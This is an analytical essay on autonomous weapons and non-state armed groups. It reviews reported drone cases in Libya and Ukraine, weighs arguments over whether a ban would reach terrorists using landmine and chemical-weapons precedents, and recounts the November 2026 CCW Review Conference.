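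*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, reproduces the Panel's paragraphs together with an article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's retreating forces. But the phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence only makes sense if the phrase refers to those systems. So one of the passages that seem to show the weapons killing people is more likely about destroyed missile launchers.

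The experts Vincent interviewed disagreed. Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the weapon had used machine learning to find its targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the government had also fired howitzers and long-range missiles in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. STM advertised software that could attack a moving vehicle or person, but its advertising is poor evidence of what the weapon did there.

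Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* was less cautious, and treated the Panel as having "revealed" that autonomous weapons had been used. The Panel's wording supports only the claim that Tripoli's forces had weapons capable of attacking autonomously. Even if they were used that way, Libya may not have been the first case. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects, so it too selects its target from sensor data.

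### Looking for a confirmed case

A 6 December 2026 search of news and research found no confirmed case of a non-state actor using a weapon that chose its own target. The cases it did find involved states. The search was brief and didn't properly cover the Houthis or Hezbollah, two of the best-equipped groups, so it may have missed a documented case.

The evidence for the earlier case is mainly a manufacturer's statement. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker said that, in a single test two years before, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy anything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeated this account from New Scientist. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in August, still qualified it with "if confirmed". The company stands to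 gain from the story because it sells drones, though that doesn't make the story false.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator, only a small computer of a kind that hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars, according to the New York Times, as summarised in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). Yildirim (2026) wrote in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that this could be the first reported case in the war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians.

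*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that Nvidia, which makes the computer, doesn't sell it in Russia, but that it is available on resale markets. An armed group could presumably buy it there too. This case is the best evidence so far that the critics' route, building from civilian parts, could lead to autonomous weapons as well as remote-controlled ones. But Russia has far more engineers than most armed groups, and far more opportunity to test its software in war.

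There is little evidence that AI guidance has spread from Ukraine to armed groups. In *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dutch Caribbean News, the analyst Rida Lyammouri said that offline AI tools can help drones in the Sahel avoid detection and jamming. He gave no example of AI choosing a target, and the only tool the article named was a chatbot that the groups also use to write press releases. Reuters described a video of a drone in Mali that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but pilots fly that type of drone remotely. If a pilot picks the vehicle and software only steers the last stretch, the drone still isn't an autonomous weapon.

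No one has confirmed that an armed group has used an autonomous weapon, but investigators would struggle to recognise such a case. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, which is unusual. A drone with one might have been under a pilot's control, or might have lost its signal and carried on alone. The groups' own accounts aren't reliable. They film their attacks for propaganda, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, but they also keep secrets, and the FLA's spokesman wouldn't tell Reuters what types of drone it used. Still, with hundreds of groups flying armed drones, regular use of autonomous ones would probably have left some trace by now.

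It may be too early to see armed groups using AI guidance. Pilot-steered attack drones spread in Ukraine in 2023, and the FLA was using them by July 2024. If AI guidance spread as fast, armed groups would get it about a year after it became common at the front. The Zaporizhzhia attack was only five months before the search. However, this forecast relies on a single precedent, and autonomous targeting is harder to learn than piloting.

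Most groups also have little need for autonomy yet, since they attack with a handful of drones at a time and have enough pilots. Jamming is a more immediate reason to want it. Myanmar's army jams the signals of the resistance's drones, which then crash in residential areas and kill civilians. ZMINA reported this as one of the reasons the resistance had stopped using them. A group in that position would benefit from drones that need no signal from a pilot, even if it owned only a dozen.

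## Whether a treaty would keep the weapons from groups that sign no treaties

Armed groups can't sign arms treaties, so a treaty can only affect them indirectly, either through the governments that make and sell weapons or through the stigma it creates around using those weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in *Making the Case* (2016) that a ban would work in both ways.

### Production and stigma

The laws of war mainly govern how armies use weapons. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would also prohibit development and production, and wrote under Contention 9 that this "would prevent the spread of fully autonomous weapons". Armed groups cannot steal, buy or be given a weapon that nobody has made. Some critics object most to banning development and production. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows whether the technology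 might make war less harmful.

In Contention 11, Human Rights Watch used the same reasoning against critics who would rather regulate the weapons, for instance by confining them to certain places or purposes. Regulated weapons would still exist, so armed groups could acquire them and override their limits. Human Rights Watch also argued that a ban is easier to enforce, because any use breaks it, whereas under regulation somebody has to judge each case. That advantage matters for governments, but a terrorist massacre is clearly illegal even without a treaty.

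Human Rights Watch made its argument about stigma in Contention 15. It thought a ban on development as well as use would create a stronger norm, which might influence even armed groups outside the treaty. It gave no example of an armed group that had given up a weapon for this reason, although some groups have.

### The objection that terrorists ignore bans

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, had opposed a ban since Human Rights Watch's first report, which he criticised in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. In July 2015 he responded to the AI researchers' open letter by arguing that nobody could stop armed autonomous robots from arriving, according to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* took him to mean that no ban could make a difference to people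 who want to build them. Ackerman noted that toy shops already sold quadcopters for a few hundred dollars, and that manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to make them fly longer and more autonomously.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had made a related argument in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected a prohibition to win wide but superficial support and to have little effect on those most likely to develop and use the weapons. They were thinking mostly of states. They also expected autonomy to arrive gradually, which would make it hard to say when a weapon had become autonomous enough to be prohibited.

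Other critics made the point about terrorists more bluntly. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, called UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" don't follow rules. The Daily Signal's *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* predicted that a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries, leaving them less able to defend themselves against everybody else. An article in The Diplomat (2015) described regulation as more realistic and warned that a "toothless ban" would undermine it. The article also raised concerns about open-source software.

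Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Toby Walsh replied to Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum within days. They repeated the open letter's warning that cheap, mass-produced weapons would reach the black market. They also noted that the weapons' supporters say soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, but seem to assume that dictators and terrorists would use the robots lawfully.

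This reply gives a reason to want a ban, though it doesn't show that a ban would stop anyone from building an autonomous weapon at home. Autonomy matters most in very large attacks, and a group would find it much easier to buy or steal a thousand drones than to build them. A ban that only prevented mass production could therefore make the largest attacks less likely, even if it did nothing about small ones.

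Human Rights Watch responded to sixteen contentions, none of which was that terrorists would ignore a ban. The closest was Contention 16, that a ban would be unrealistic and ineffective, but the critics who raised it doubted that states would join or comply. Human Rights Watch replied that many states had joined earlier treaties, which is little evidence of how Islamic State would respond to a ban.

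Contention 15 supports the critics. To reassure people worried about self-driving cars, Human Rights Watch explained that the ban would cover only research on technology that was explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or had no other use. Civilian robotics and remote-controlled drones would remain legal. That limit is reasonable, but an armed group building its own weapon would start with these technologies. Companies could still sell the small computer that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone. The ban Human Rights Watch describes would therefore hardly affect groups that build their own weapons, and the claim that it "would prevent the spread" is too strong.

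A treaty could still apply to some people who build these weapons, through national criminal law. The Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to punish people under their jurisdiction who do what it prohibits. A similar rule might let police arrest a group for assembling autonomous weapons before it attacked anyone. It would make less difference in northern Mali, where the government can't arrest the people already flying armed drones.

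### What happened with landmines

Galliott cited the landmine ban as an example of a useless ban, while Human Rights Watch counts it as a success. Both have a point. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. But armed groups still use them. The 2015 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report from the campaign behind the treaty, found such use in at least ten countries. The 2024 edition found it in at least five countries and territories, with more suspected around the Sahel. The number rises and falls with the wars being fought, so the drop isn't good evidence that stigma deters armed groups from using mines.

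Armed groups now mostly make their own mines. In 2018, the *Monitor* recorded 6,897 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives, and improvised mines caused 3,789 of them, more than half. The treaty therefore seems to have cut the supply of factory-made mines without stopping groups from building substitutes. Losing the factory-made supply might hinder groups more with autonomous drones, because a reliable drone is much harder to make than a mine, although the software is easy to copy.

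There is also some evidence that the stigma created by a ban can influence armed groups. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, invites them to renounce antipersonnel mines by signing its Deed of Commitment. More than 50 groups have signed since 2000. One of them, the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,000 mines by 2019.

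But stigma probably works best on the groups that worry people least. Groups like Polisario want foreign governments to recognise them, and giving up mines helps with that. Islamic State did not seek their recognition, and it mined whole towns in Iraq and Syria. Some groups that pledged to give up mines may also have had little use for them in the first place.

The stigma has recently weakened among governments too. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, the first countries to do so. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure, since countries that feared an invasion would be reluctant to give up a weapon their enemy was using.

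### Chemical weapons and Resolution 1540

Human Rights Watch also cited the prohibitions on chemical weapons as a precedent. The best-known chemical attacks by a non-state actor are those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed about twenty people with nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks provide little evidence about whether a production ban works, because the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only in 1997. They do show that mass killing can be hard even for a wealthy group with trained chemists.

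Islamic State is a better test. By November 2016, IHS Conflict Monitor had counted at least 52 times that the group used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, both members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. These weapons were mostly crude and killed far fewer people than the group's bombs did. This is consistent with the argument by Russell and his co-authors that a ban can leave terrorists with home-made weapons much less effective than those a state could have produced. But the chemical weapons may also have killed fewer people because such weapons are hard to use well.

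In Syria, the government used chemical weapons far more than the terrorists did. In a 2019 study, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Most of the attacks came after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

The convention also lets inspectors monitor particular chemicals and the factories that make them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would lack this tool, because an autonomous drone consists of cameras, motors, small computers and code, which people buy and share for so many other purposes that inspectors couldn't keep track of them.

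In April 2004 the UN Security Council also addressed non-state actors more directly, adopting Resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States may not help non-state actors get these weapons, and must make it a crime for such actors to produce, acquire or use them. States must also guard the relevant materials and control exports. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that have stayed out of the treaties. It covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver one of these weapons.

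The Security Council could adopt something similar for autonomous weapons. This would address the worry about terrorists better than a general ban would, and military powers might find it easier to accept because no army would have to give anything up. But states' stocks would keep growing, and, like export controls, the measure would do nothing to protect protesters.

A government can also ignore such a duty. Security Council Resolution 1373 has required states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists since 2001, and the Council has specifically prohibited arming the Houthis since 2015. Iran has been accused of arming them despite the ban.

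### From a total ban to two tiers

In 2016 Human Rights Watch called for an "absolute" ban. Today the main proposal is to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) quotes the General Assembly's reference to a binding treaty "with prohibitions and regulations". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and would restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

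The campaigners have changed their position less than this suggests, because the terms have also changed. The campaign still wants to prohibit weapons without meaningful human control, which it called "fully autonomous weapons" in 2016. The term "autonomous weapons" now covers a wider class, including missile defences that few people want to ban.

Still, Contention 11 counts against the second tier. Suppose an army lawfully owns autonomous drones that attack only tanks, and an armed group captures some. The rules on their use then have no effect, and perhaps only software prevents the drones from attacking people. Human Rights Watch warned about this in 2016, and the danger is the same whether or not the treaty also prohibits other weapons.

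Regulation can reduce the danger somewhat. The CCW's group of governmental experts has spent years drafting "elements" for an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) includes a measure for states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time, or that the weapons disable or destroy themselves. That would help with captured weapons until somebody learned to override the mechanism. A total ban would avoid the problem, but only if the main producers accepted it. If they refused, their weapons could reach non-state groups without even these safeguards.

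The experts' draft, dated 18 December 2025, would also have states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with" the laws of war, except for a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. The draft doesn't mention non-state actors. If a careful army could use a weapon lawfully, the rule wouldn't stop a government from giving it to a militia, which could then use it to kill civilians. Another provision addresses the problem more directly by requiring states to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction.

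### The Review Conference of November 2026

The UN General Assembly has mentioned the spread to armed groups in each of its yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 it expressed concern about "proliferation, including to non-State actors", and in 2024 it added "unauthorized recipients". It repeated the longer wording in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which it adopted by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Each time the phrase is in the preamble, among the Assembly's general concerns. In the four operative paragraphs of the 2025 resolution, the Assembly does not ask governments to do anything about such proliferation.

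Stop Killer Robots has at least taken up the phrase, quoting it in the opening sentence of *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), its report on an earlier committee vote on the same resolution.

By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 CCW members. The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

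The CCW's 128 member states met for their Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted (Stanciuc, *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'*, 2026). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

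On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates spent most of the rest of the week on wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another in the hope of winning over the two powers. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone from the text.

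The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. A group of experts will report in 2028, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, reported no argument over transfers or armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute later warned NPR that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors could easily buy some autonomous weapons or even make them.

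Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines and cluster munitions, and without a Russian veto they could write stricter rules on production and transfers. But the countries that resisted in Geneva include Russia, the United States, Turkey and Israel, and the Kargu-2 is made in Turkey and the Harpy in Israel. If these countries stayed out, they could keep stockpiling the weapons and supplying any armed groups they chose, and the treaty would have to affect those groups mainly through stigma.
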